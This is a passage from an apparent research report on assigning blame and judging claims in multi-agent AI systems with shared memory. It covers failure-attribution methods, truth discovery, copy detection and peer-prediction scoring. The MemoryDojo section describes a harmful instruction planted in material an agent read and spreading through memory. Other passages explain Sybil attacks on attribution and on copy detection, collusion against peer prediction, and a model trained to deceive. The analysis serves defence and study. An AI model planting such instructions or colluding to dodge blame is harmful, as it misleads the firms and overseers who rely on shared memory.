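Re-running the agents takes substantial resources and is often impossible. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses only the log to examine how each agent handled the information it received. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that were farthest apart. Another agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A record of dependencies would link the answer to both steps, without showing that only the second was wrong.

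BLADE first uses a model to estimate which earlier steps each step relied on. For each step, the model then takes up to two likely sources and judges whether the receiving agent used each one faithfully, misread it, adopted it without checking, passed on an error already in it, or repaired that error. Finally, the model reads the whole log again with these findings and names the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one without a finding, because an agent may correct a mistake later or the mistake may have no effect.

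Two of these labels would fit the handoff from A to B. B passed on an existing error, but B also adopted a figure without checking it, which BLADE counts as one way of introducing an error. B's penalty could therefore depend on which label the model gave a slightly higher probability.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failures in five groups, without supplying the right answers. Averaged over the groups, BLADE found the right step in 57.6% of cases and the right agent in 66.8%. The same model reached 52.0% and 60.3% when given the whole log at once. Researchers had created most of the failures by inserting an error into a run. On the agent system Magentic-One, which had both inserted and natural failures, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the runs with inserted errors but in only 31.0% of those that had failed naturally, where it did no better than binary search. Some of that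 gap may come from differences in the length and difficulty of the runs.

A method can also find inserted errors by detecting traces of the insertion, without working out what caused the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that read the reasoning in each step separately and never compared steps. It found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in two groups of runs from the benchmark that supplied BLADE's artificial failures. BLADE's test used other groups, though, and Guo and colleagues removed log fields that gave away the inserted step. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones. Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how a method would perform in a real dispute.

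An audit's individual findings are much weaker evidence than its final verdict. In the natural failures, only 11.9% of the agent decisions that BLADE marked as possibly introducing an error were the decisive step. An operator who penalized every marked decision would mostly penalize ones that hadn't determined the outcome, though some of those may still have been careless.

In a related approach, Liao and colleagues trace the flow of information back from the symptom, look for errors that spread and agents stuck in loops, and select at most four candidate causes. They then use a model to judge whether correcting each candidate would have made the run succeed. On the two parts of Who&When, this improved on the best earlier step accuracy by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points.

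### Finding the stored text behind an answer

The methods so far search a log for the step that caused the wrong answer. When an agent uses *retrieval*, software searches a large store of text for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context. An investigator can then look for the passage that led to the answer, rather than a step in the log. Researchers have built several tools for this, mainly to catch attackers who plant false text.

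RAGForensics retrieves the top passages for the question and asks a language model which of them would lead to the wrong answer. It removes those and searches again until it finds no more suspect passages in the top results. RAGOrigin scores each candidate passage by how high it ranks in the search, how close it is in meaning to the question, and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. It then uses the scores to split the passages into two clusters, one suspect and one not.

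TracLLM, which is designed for long contexts, divides the text into groups and measures how much each group contributed to the answer. It discards the groups that contributed least, splits the rest, and repeats the process until only single passages remain. AttnTrace uses the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, so it needs access to the model. Passages that make the same claim can split the attention between them, making each look less important, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random selections of passages.

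For C's order, this kind of tool should return both A's entry and B's, because both support 400 °C. It can't determine from the text which entry came first or whether one was copied from the other, so that information has to come from the provenance record.

Sometimes the search won't return the original entry at all. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted a harmful instruction once in material that an agent read, and tracked it through later sessions with five memory systems. They call it *persistence* when a later session retrieves an entry that the planted text affected from the start, and *propagation* when the retrieved entry took up the instruction later, for instance because the agent obeyed it and stored a note about what it had done.

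Among the sessions that retrieved the instruction, between 18% and 40% retrieved at least one of these later copies, depending on the memory system. When Yang and colleagues tuned the planted text to each system, the range rose to 37% to 63%. Sessions that retrieved a copy usually retrieved the original too. But with one system, Graphiti, 18% of the sessions that retrieved a tuned instruction found only later copies. In those sessions, an investigator who looked only at what the agent had retrieved would blame the writer of a copy.

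The study covered instructions planted in one agent's memory, and false facts may spread differently. Still, it suggests that investigators will often find an original together with its copies and then have to divide the blame among them.

### Dividing the blame between A and B

The simplest test, *leave-one-out*, removes one entry and checks whether the outcome changes. Suppose either entry alone is enough to make C order the valve. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if C orders the valve when the memory contains the set of entries *S*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then *v*(∅) = 0 and *v*({A}) = *v*({B}) = *v*({A,B}) = 1. Removing A's entry changes the outcome by *v*({A,B}) − *v*({B}) = 1 − 1 = 0. The same holds for B's entry, so leave-one-out assigns no blame to either, even though together they caused the order.

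The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, avoids this. Add the entries one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, credit an entry with the change it makes when it arrives, and then take the average:

| Order of arrival | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

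For *n* entries, the Shapley value of entry *i* is the sum, over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the entries in *S* arrive before *i*. The values always add up to the total effect, so they can't leave the failure unexplained as leave-one-out did. But they are still wrong for setting a penalty, because A and B each get one half though only A introduced the error.

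The result also depends on how many agents copied A. If nine had, and any one entry were enough to cause the wrong answer, each of the ten agents would get one tenth. A's operator could exploit this with a Sybil attack, adding nine fake agents that repeat the claim. This would reduce A's share from one half to one eleventh, and the operator could then abandon the fake agents along with their shares.

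The function *v* treats the entries as if they had appeared independently, but B's entry exists only because B read A's. It is better to calculate what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, rather than what happens when someone deletes entries from the finished memory. Let *w*(*S*) be 1 if the failure occurs when only the mistakes in *S* happen, where A's mistake is misreading the table and B's is not checking the figure. If A reads the table correctly, B copies a correct figure, so *w*(∅) = *w*({B}) = 0. If A misreads it, A's entry is enough to mislead C whatever B does, so *w*({A}) = *w*({A,B}) = 1. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value now both give A all the blame.

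If C instead orders only when two entries agree, the failure requires both mistakes, because if B had checked the data sheet, it would have written 300 °C and C would have seen a conflict. Only *w*({A,B}) then equals 1. Leave-one-out assigns full blame to both A and B, while the Shapley value gives each one half. The equal split is defensible because either agent could have prevented the order. The first calculation also gave one half each, but only because it ignored the copying.

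To use the better calculation, an investigator must know that B copied A and how C makes decisions. Confirming the copying requires a parent link or a log of what B read, and learning how C decides requires re-running it. Because 20 entries have more than a million possible combinations, investigators would have to test a sample. Canale and Soulis mention Causal Agent Replay, a method that re-runs agents and uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact. Its developer validated it on synthetic models, so it is unclear how well it would divide blame among real agents.

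### Penalties with these error rates

Suppose an operator automatically penalized whichever agent a method named after each failure. The published accuracies imply the following numbers of misdirected penalties:

| Method and failures | Right agent | Wrongly penalized per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading whole logs (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.5% | 46 |
| Searching full logs, right answer supplied (Chen and colleagues) | 65.9% | 34 |
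| Searching full logs, no right answer (Chen and colleagues) | 59.1% | 41 |
| BLADE, average of five groups (Guo and colleagues) | 66.8% | 33 |
| BLADE, natural failures of Magentic-One (Guo and colleagues) | 58.6% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5, long runs (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 18 |

Even with the best accuracy in the table, a scheme would penalize the wrong agent in almost one failure out of five. Each mistake also lets the real culprit go, which weakens deterrence and affects how large a deposit has to be. The benchmarks include only failures that an agent caused, but a valve can also fail because a worker damaged it during installation. A method that always names an agent would then accuse an innocent one, so a penalty scheme needs the option of blaming nobody.

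Collecting verdicts over many failures helps to some extent. In the hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent that all three methods blamed most often was also the one the experts blamed most often, even though many individual verdicts were wrong. But this only averages out random errors. If a method tends to miss early mistakes, it will keep blaming agents like B and C for errors that agents like A introduced. An agent that does most of the work or handles the hardest sources will also get more blame than one that contributes little.

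Agreement between models is another useful signal. Canale and Soulis found that corrections at the step most other models had chosen improved success by 48.1 percentage points, compared with 30.5 points for corrections at other steps. Agreement isn't proof, since models can share blind spots. A penalty would have a stronger basis if software had recorded a complete chain of parent links and re-runs showed that correcting the suspected claim prevents the failure while a placebo doesn't. The accused source would still need a way to appeal.

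Until such evidence is available, automatic attribution is better suited to choosing what people should check. Guo and colleagues estimate that running BLADE on all 1,228 failures cost about $1.90. The experts who labeled Who&When spent 27 minutes on each failure. C's firm could run such a tool after every failed order, mark the suspected entries as unsettled, and have a person check the data sheet before anyone loses money.

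## Estimating how reliable sources are when some copy others

Logs help C's firm assign blame after the valve has failed. Before ordering, C has to decide how much to believe the entries it finds. It could give more weight to writers with a good record, but nobody has checked most of their past claims. *Truth discovery* methods address this problem by estimating the sources' accuracy and the truth of their claims together, using only a list of which source made which claim.

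### Five agents against two

Suppose seven agents have entered a rating for the valve. Five give 400 °C and two give 300 °C. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe the basic procedure as a loop:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, calculate how probable each answer is, given the accuracy of the sources behind it.
3. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability of its answers.
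4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

For step 2, assume that 400 and 300 °C are the only possible answers and are initially equally likely. If the true rating is 400 °C, five agents are right and two are wrong, which has probability 0.8⁵ × 0.2². If it is 300 °C, the probability is 0.8² × 0.2⁵. The first probability is (0.8/0.2)³ = 64 times the second, so the odds are 64 to 1 for 400 °C.

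Step 3 then updates the agents' estimated accuracy. If each agent has also answered nine other questions, and each of those answers still has an 80% probability of being correct, the estimate rises to 0.82 for the five agents and falls to 0.72 for the two. Repeating step 2 with these estimates gives odds of about 277 to 1, even though nobody has checked a data sheet in the meantime. This is reasonable if the seven agents worked independently.

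If four of the five copied the other, only one independent agent supports 400 °C, against two for 300 °C. The odds are now 4¹/4² = 1/4, or 4 to 1 against 400 °C. A copier may also check some entries itself, so its vote can count in part, according to the chance that it reached the answer independently:

| The four agents | Votes for 400 °C | Votes for 300 °C | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied nothing | 5 | 2 | 64 to 1 for 400 °C |
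| Copy 80% of their entries | 1.8 | 2 | 1.3 to 1 for 300 °C |
| Copied this entry | 1 | 2 | 4 to 1 for 300 °C |

A loop that ignores copying would therefore accept the wrong rating and lower its trust in the two agents that were right.

Researchers at Google used an extended version of the loop to score websites by the correctness of their facts. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web, and the method produced scores for 119 million pages. The programs misread pages far more often than the pages contained errors, so the method also estimates how reliable each program is. Otherwise a page would lose trust for a claim it didn't contain. In a shared memory, A could lose trust in the same way if B misquoted it.

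The scores differed sharply from PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Another 12 had too little beyond trivial facts, such as that a Hindi film is in Hindi. An agent could raise its own score by filling the memory with such facts.

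*Knowledge-Based Trust* left copying among billions of pages as an open problem, although researchers already had a method for smaller collections.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

False reports often spread by copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), showed how to detect copying from the claims alone. Their method relies on questions usually having one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful agents will agree on correct ratings even if neither has read the other's entries, but they will seldom arrive at the same wrong rating by chance, so shared errors suggest copying.

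Suppose that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Each question that two sources have both answered then changes the odds that one copies the other:

| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
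| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | ÷ 5 |

One shared mistake counts for about as much as twenty shared correct answers.

This calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, so Dong and colleagues estimate copying and correct answers together, in repeated rounds. Each round estimates who copies whom, discounts the copied votes, and then re-estimates the answers and the sources' accuracy. Copy detection has to begin in the first round. Otherwise a widely copied falsehood can win the first vote, and its copiers then appear to share only correct answers.

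In their worked example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, while the fourth and fifth copy the third with a few changes. Plain voting gets three of the employers wrong. After one round, the full method rates the third source slightly above the first, at 0.53 against 0.52. By the last round, it rates the first source 0.97 and the third 0.40, and all five answers are correct. The method gives nearly even odds on who copied whom among the last three sources, but in a shared memory the times of the entries would usually show this.

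Dong and colleagues also tested the method on 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the author names on the covers of 100 books. Plain voting got 71% of the books right. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. But in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copies did worse than plain voting. Being copied often was a poor sign of quality, since a vote among the ten most-copied bookstores got only 58% right.

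An attacker who creates many false sources (a Sybil attack) can make the copying among them harder to recognise. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 false sources that copied everything from one another couldn't get a single false value accepted. Four were enough when the first answered all the other questions correctly and the remaining three copied 80% of its entries and filled in the rest at random. Falsifying five values at once this way took more than 700 sources, but a valve seller may need only one false rating.

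The method also needs pairs of sources that have answered many of the same questions. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had ten or more books in common. Purchasing agents that order different parts may overlap even less.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Unlike bookstores, which mostly copy lists of names, agents rewrite what they read. The *Correlated Promotion Benchmark* (September 2026), Li and colleagues' tests in which agents repeated uncontested falsehoods, shows how well different rules for admitting claims handle this rewriting.

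One part of the benchmark compares each rule's decisions with a fixed standard on 1,200 prepared cases, built largely from public fact-checking collections. In the live part, six agents work together for six rounds. They receive documents, read the shared memory and propose claims. For each claim, the rule decides whether to promote it to the shared memory, request more evidence, leave it with the agent or abstain. A separate consumer agent then answers a question using only the shared memory.

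All the facts in the live part are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents copy others. In one scenario, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and another reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record confirming Kyle's appointment.

Li and colleagues tested eight rules with Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Each model ran 100 configurations of the live test, acting as the six agents, the consumer and, where the rule required one, the judge. The table gives the range across the four models. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

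| Rule | When it promotes a claim | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share nothing | Never | 0% | 0% |
| Share everything | Always | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | A language model approves it | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent-source vote | Two sources support it after near-duplicates are merged | 11–18% | 17% |
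| DEPEN | It has enough support after discounting suspected copiers, as in the 2009 method | 11–18% | 15–17% |
| Review all correlated | Its support doesn't appear correlated; otherwise it goes to review | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source type | A recent, authoritative document supports it and nothing contradicts it | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Majority voting changed little because agents cited documents that supported their claims and seldom showed contradictions. The three rules that remove duplicates reduced false answers, but mainly by keeping claims out. They promoted only 5% to 13% of true claims, compared with 12% to 33% of false ones. An agent with a single correct document can't satisfy a rule that requires two separate sources, so a lone correction to A's entry would probably fail too.

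The source-type rule had the best balance, but it relies on each document's declared type. Li and colleagues tested this by adding copies of a false claim in different forms. The duplicate-removing rules stopped every word-for-word copy, but when the copy was a paraphrase, like B's, the consumer gave the false answer in 65% to 72% of runs. The source-type rule stopped the paraphrase when it was declared as web text, but when it was declared as an official register, the consumer gave the false answer in 70% of runs. Labels that the software fixes when a document is written, as in Louck's design, could prevent such false declarations.

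Better copy detection solves only part of the problem, because two separate sources can still both be wrong. In a further test with two of the models, one rule received the true copying relationships, which no real system would have. It rejected every copy, but when a second, independently worded document supported a false claim, it promoted the claim 95% of the time, compared with 90% for true claims.

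Once a false claim was in the memory, its effect depended on whether the consumer could also see a true one. In 553 tests with one false entry and no true one, the consumer repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. In 160 tests with one of each, it gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers another 29%. The protection from a true entry seemed to weaken as false entries accumulated, and the researchers measured it only in scenarios where an official document later confirmed the truth. Still, the result is a reason to keep a disputed 300 °C entry visible beside A's 400 °C, even if it isn't yet clear which is correct.

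Much of the repetition came from agents reading the shared memory. When agents running on Claude Opus 5 could no longer read it, they proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3. The number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27, because the false claims had come from the documents. These tests let every claim into the memory, so they don't show whether the extra repetition would cause errors under a rule that counts support.

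Repetition may do more damage over longer periods. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a single agent that answers questions from its own memory, writes the answers back, and never deletes anything. By the end of a run, the memory tended to be either mostly true or almost entirely false. A consistency check for new entries helped the false majority and drove the false share to 99.3% with every model. Marking where entries came from helped only when the marks were correlated with the truth.

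### Mistakes that agents share without copying

*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a source that did not copy it. It is weaker evidence when the sources tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a valve's data sheet lists 300 °C for steam in one column and 400 °C for dry air in the next. Five agents built on the same model each open the sheet and read the wrong column. The provenance record correctly shows five separate readings, but the agents share the weakness that caused the error.

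Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from panels of language models that judge answers or label text. Researchers measure how strongly the models' errors correlate, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels and found an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar losses:

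| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because many of the questions were ambiguous and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

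The added effect of a shared model family is less clear. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.05, and Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one company and those from several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were individually more accurate. The link with accuracy may explain why leading models from rival companies make the same errors.

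With the figures from *SynthAVE*, five agents from one family would be worth about 1.6 independent agents, and two from different families about 1.5. The five-to-two majority for 400 °C would then be close to a tie. This is a rough guide, because the formula measures lost information, not how often a majority will be right. Agents with the same model, instructions and tools could be even more alike than models from one family.

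Copy detection is also less reliable when models make the same mistakes without copying. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on legal questions. The earlier calculation assumed 10%, so one shared mistake raised the odds of copying by a factor of 40. At 60% the factor drops to about 7, and at 87% to about 5. It drops further if the models also tend to fail on the same questions. A system that kept the original assumption would wrongly flag agents for copying when they had only misread the same table. Shared mistakes would also undermine payments for agreeing with a peer. Medians and trimmed means would be affected too, because they ignore extreme values and can fail when most contributors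 make the same error.

More sophisticated ways of counting votes have helped only a little so far. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, a 1979 forerunner of truth discovery that estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct answers. On one dataset it scored 70.7%, while a simple majority vote scored 72.0%. On its best dataset, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the assumption of independent errors, and *CARE* (2026) models hidden causes that the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

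A more direct remedy is to choose sources that differ more. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3%, because the small models made many more mistakes.

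Known answers help as well. When Google's researchers used facts from an existing database to set their initial estimates of each source's accuracy, the average squared error of the resulting probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The firms in the valve example could record which model each agent runs on and compare some of the agent's past entries with data sheets. If the same five agents had repeatedly made the same errors, the memory could count them as little more than one source. The firms would have no known answers to use for claims that no one can look up.

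## Judging a claim when no one can check it directly

The maker's data sheet can settle an argument about the valve's temperature rating, but many claims in a shared memory can't be checked against a document like that. Agent A might write that the valve will still seal after a year on a steam line. Nobody can know that until the year is over, but the firms can wait for the outcome and pay according to how good the forecast was. Another agent might write that a reseller passes off refurbished valves as new. The reseller will deny it, and its customers may never be able to prove it, so the firms have to compare agents' reports with one another or ask someone to decide.

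### Claims that time will settle

Suppose the firms ask A for the probability *r* that the valve will still seal after a year. After the year, they set *x* to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and pay A by a formula that depends on *r* and *x*, called a *scoring rule*. The rule is *proper* if a source expects to earn the most by stating the probability it believes.

The best-known proper rule uses the Brier score, which is the squared error (*x* − *r*)², and pays 1 minus that score. If A believes the probability is *p*, its expected payment is

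*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what A states, and it lowers A's expected payment unless *r* = *p*. With a belief of 0.8, A expects 0.84 from stating 0.8, but 0.80 from claiming certainty and 0.75 from stating 0.5. Without the squaring, the firms would pay 1 − |*x* − *r*|, and A would expect 0.68 from stating 0.8 but 0.80 from claiming certainty, so it would do better to exaggerate.

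A misstatement costs the source (*r* − *p*)², which may be less than it gains from the lie. A valve seller's agent that believes 0.2 and states 0.9 loses 0.49 of the payment unit. If the unit is $10, the lie costs $4.90, which one extra sale would cover. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. An agent that reports only on valves with a 99% chance of lasting the year will average 0.99 without any special knowledge, so the firms should compare agents only on the same claims.

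### Paying agents to predict each other

There will never be an outcome to check the claim about the reseller against. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced *peer prediction*, a method for product reviews and similar ratings that uses another source's report in place of the outcome. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false, and each firm's inspection of its own valves gives the right answer 80% of the time. Agents E and F, at different firms, each report on the claim.

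1. E's inspection finds signs of refurbishing, so E believes the claim with probability 0.8.
2. E can now work out what F probably found. F's inspection will also show signs with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If E had found none, this figure would be 0.32.
3. E reports only "true" or "false". The software turns "true" into a forecast of 0.68 that F will say "true", and "false" into a forecast of 0.32.
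4. F reports, and the software pays E 1 minus the squared error of that forecast, counting F's "true" as 1 and "false" as 0.

E's expected payment depends on what both agents do:

| E's behaviour | F's behaviour | E expects |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Reports honestly | 0.78 |
| Says "true" without inspecting | Reports honestly | 0.72 |
| Reports the opposite of what it found | Reports honestly | 0.65 |
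| Always says "true" | Always says "true" | 0.90 |

Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. Miller and colleagues also showed that the payments can be scaled up to reward effort. Inspecting raises E's payment by about 0.065 units here, so if an inspection costs 5 cents, each unit must be worth more than 77 cents.

The last row shows the method's main weakness. Always saying "true" is also an equilibrium, and it earns a higher reward than honest reporting. Two agents with the same operator could agree to do this, so the method is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The software also has to know the prior probability and the accuracy of inspections before it can turn a report into a forecast. For a reseller that nobody has dealt with before, it would have to guess both.

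### Answers that are more common than expected

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need to know the prior. Each agent gives its own answer and also forecasts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score of an agent that gives answer *k* as the sum of two parts:

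- **Information score:** ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ), where *x̄*ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer *k* and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share.
- **Prediction score:** the sum over all answers *j* of *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ), where *y*ⱼ is the agent's own forecast. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than the group expected. Suppose five agents say that the reseller is honest, and each expects 95% of the group to agree. Two others have found signs of refurbishing and answer "refurbished", but they expect 80% of the group to say "honest" because they know that few firms inspect their valves. The average forecast for "refurbished" is about 7%, but 29% of the group gives that answer, so its information score is ln(0.286/0.074) = 1.35. The score for "honest" is −0.24. A majority vote would have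 chosen "honest" over the answer of the two agents that had inspected their valves.

Agents no longer gain by all agreeing on an answer in advance. If everyone says "true" and forecasts that everyone will, the share equals the forecast and each agent scores ln 1 = 0. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the whole group's scores always add up to zero, so the group can't raise its total by colluding, but some of its members can still collude to raise theirs. If a rival had created the two dissenting agents to smear an honest reseller, they would get much the same high score at the expense of the other five. Prelec's guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium applies only to large groups whose members share the same prior beliefs.

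Language models can easily supply both answers and forecasts, and researchers have used these to train a single model and to choose among several models' answers. Mytsyk and colleagues used the prediction score to train a model not to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. They treated many responses from the same model as the group and never supplied the right answers. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without the prediction score, the improvement disappeared. This training rewards a model for stating what it believes, so it helps only to the extent that those beliefs are correct.

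Choosing among several models' answers has gone less well. The *surprisingly popular* rule accepts whichever answer is more common than the respondents predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with majority voting and three other rules, using five open models and 25 responses from each. None of the rules was consistently more accurate than a single response. On a small set of expert-level questions, the answer the surprisingly popular rule rejected was right 80% of the time. The rule depends on a minority that knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the correct one, and they often made the same mistakes.

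In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 items from code reviews. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy better, with a calibration error 21% to 32% lower. The method might therefore help set how much confidence to place in a memory entry, but not determine whether the entry is true. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) may offer better ways to use the same information. It presents two voting rules for models that differ in quality and make related errors, and one of them inverts the surprisingly popular rule.

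### Scoring many claims at once

Later mechanisms remove the reward for always giving the same answer by comparing two agents over many claims. Suppose E and F each judge the same 100 claims, half of them true, and each is right 80% of the time. On average, their reports fall into this pattern:

| | F says "true" | F says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| E says "true" | 34 | 16 |
| E says "false" | 16 | 34 |

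The determinant of this table is 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900. It would be zero if E always said "true", because the bottom row would be empty, or if E tossed a coin, because every cell would contain 25. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split the claims into two batches and reward each agent with the product of the two determinants. Calculating this reward requires neither a prior nor any correct answers.

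An agent that reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one, because both determinants turn negative and their product stays positive. Including a few claims with known answers would reveal the reversal. Copying is a more serious problem. If F simply repeats E's reports, the table has 50 in two opposite corners and zero in the others, and its determinant is 2,500, so two agents that copy each other would earn far more than two honest ones. The proof that honesty earns the most assumes that the reports are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because their models work separately, but models that work separately still make the same mistakes.

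In their experiment, three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged a fourth model's answers and repeatedly adjusted their judgments to earn higher rewards. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their majority vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the best existing method. Rewarding honest reports can't produce knowledge that none of the models has, however. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 23%, still slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

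Counting answers works only if there are few possible answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends peer prediction to free text by using a separate model, the predictor, to estimate how likely another agent's answer is, first without and then with the answer of the agent being scored. That agent's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability, on the theory that an honest and informative answer makes other answers easier to predict.

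The predictor can be much weaker than the agents it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive and then retrained it with peer-prediction scores. A predictor with 135 million parameters restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. Model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

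The method also fails in ways that matter for a shared memory. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four agents, liars scored higher than honest agents once they made up half the group, though a smaller predictor was more resistant to this. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The claims in a purchasing memory resemble general knowledge more than mathematics.

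### Claims that stand unless someone objects

The firms could also pay people to decide. Blockchain projects have built juries whose members deposit tokens and lose some if they vote with the minority. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens. Augur, an early prediction market, lets token holders stake on an outcome and others challenge it with larger stakes.

Calling a jury for every claim would be slow and expensive. An *optimistic oracle* accepts a claim automatically unless someone challenges it in time. (An oracle, in this field, is a service that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain.) UMA, which runs the best-known one, describes the procedure as follows:

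1. Someone posts a question with instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the bond, and a challenge period.
2. A proposer submits an answer and puts up the bond.
3. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with the reward.
4. A challenger can object by putting up a bond as well. The dispute then goes to people who have staked UMA's tokens.
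5. These people vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins when it has at least 65% of the staked tokens behind it.
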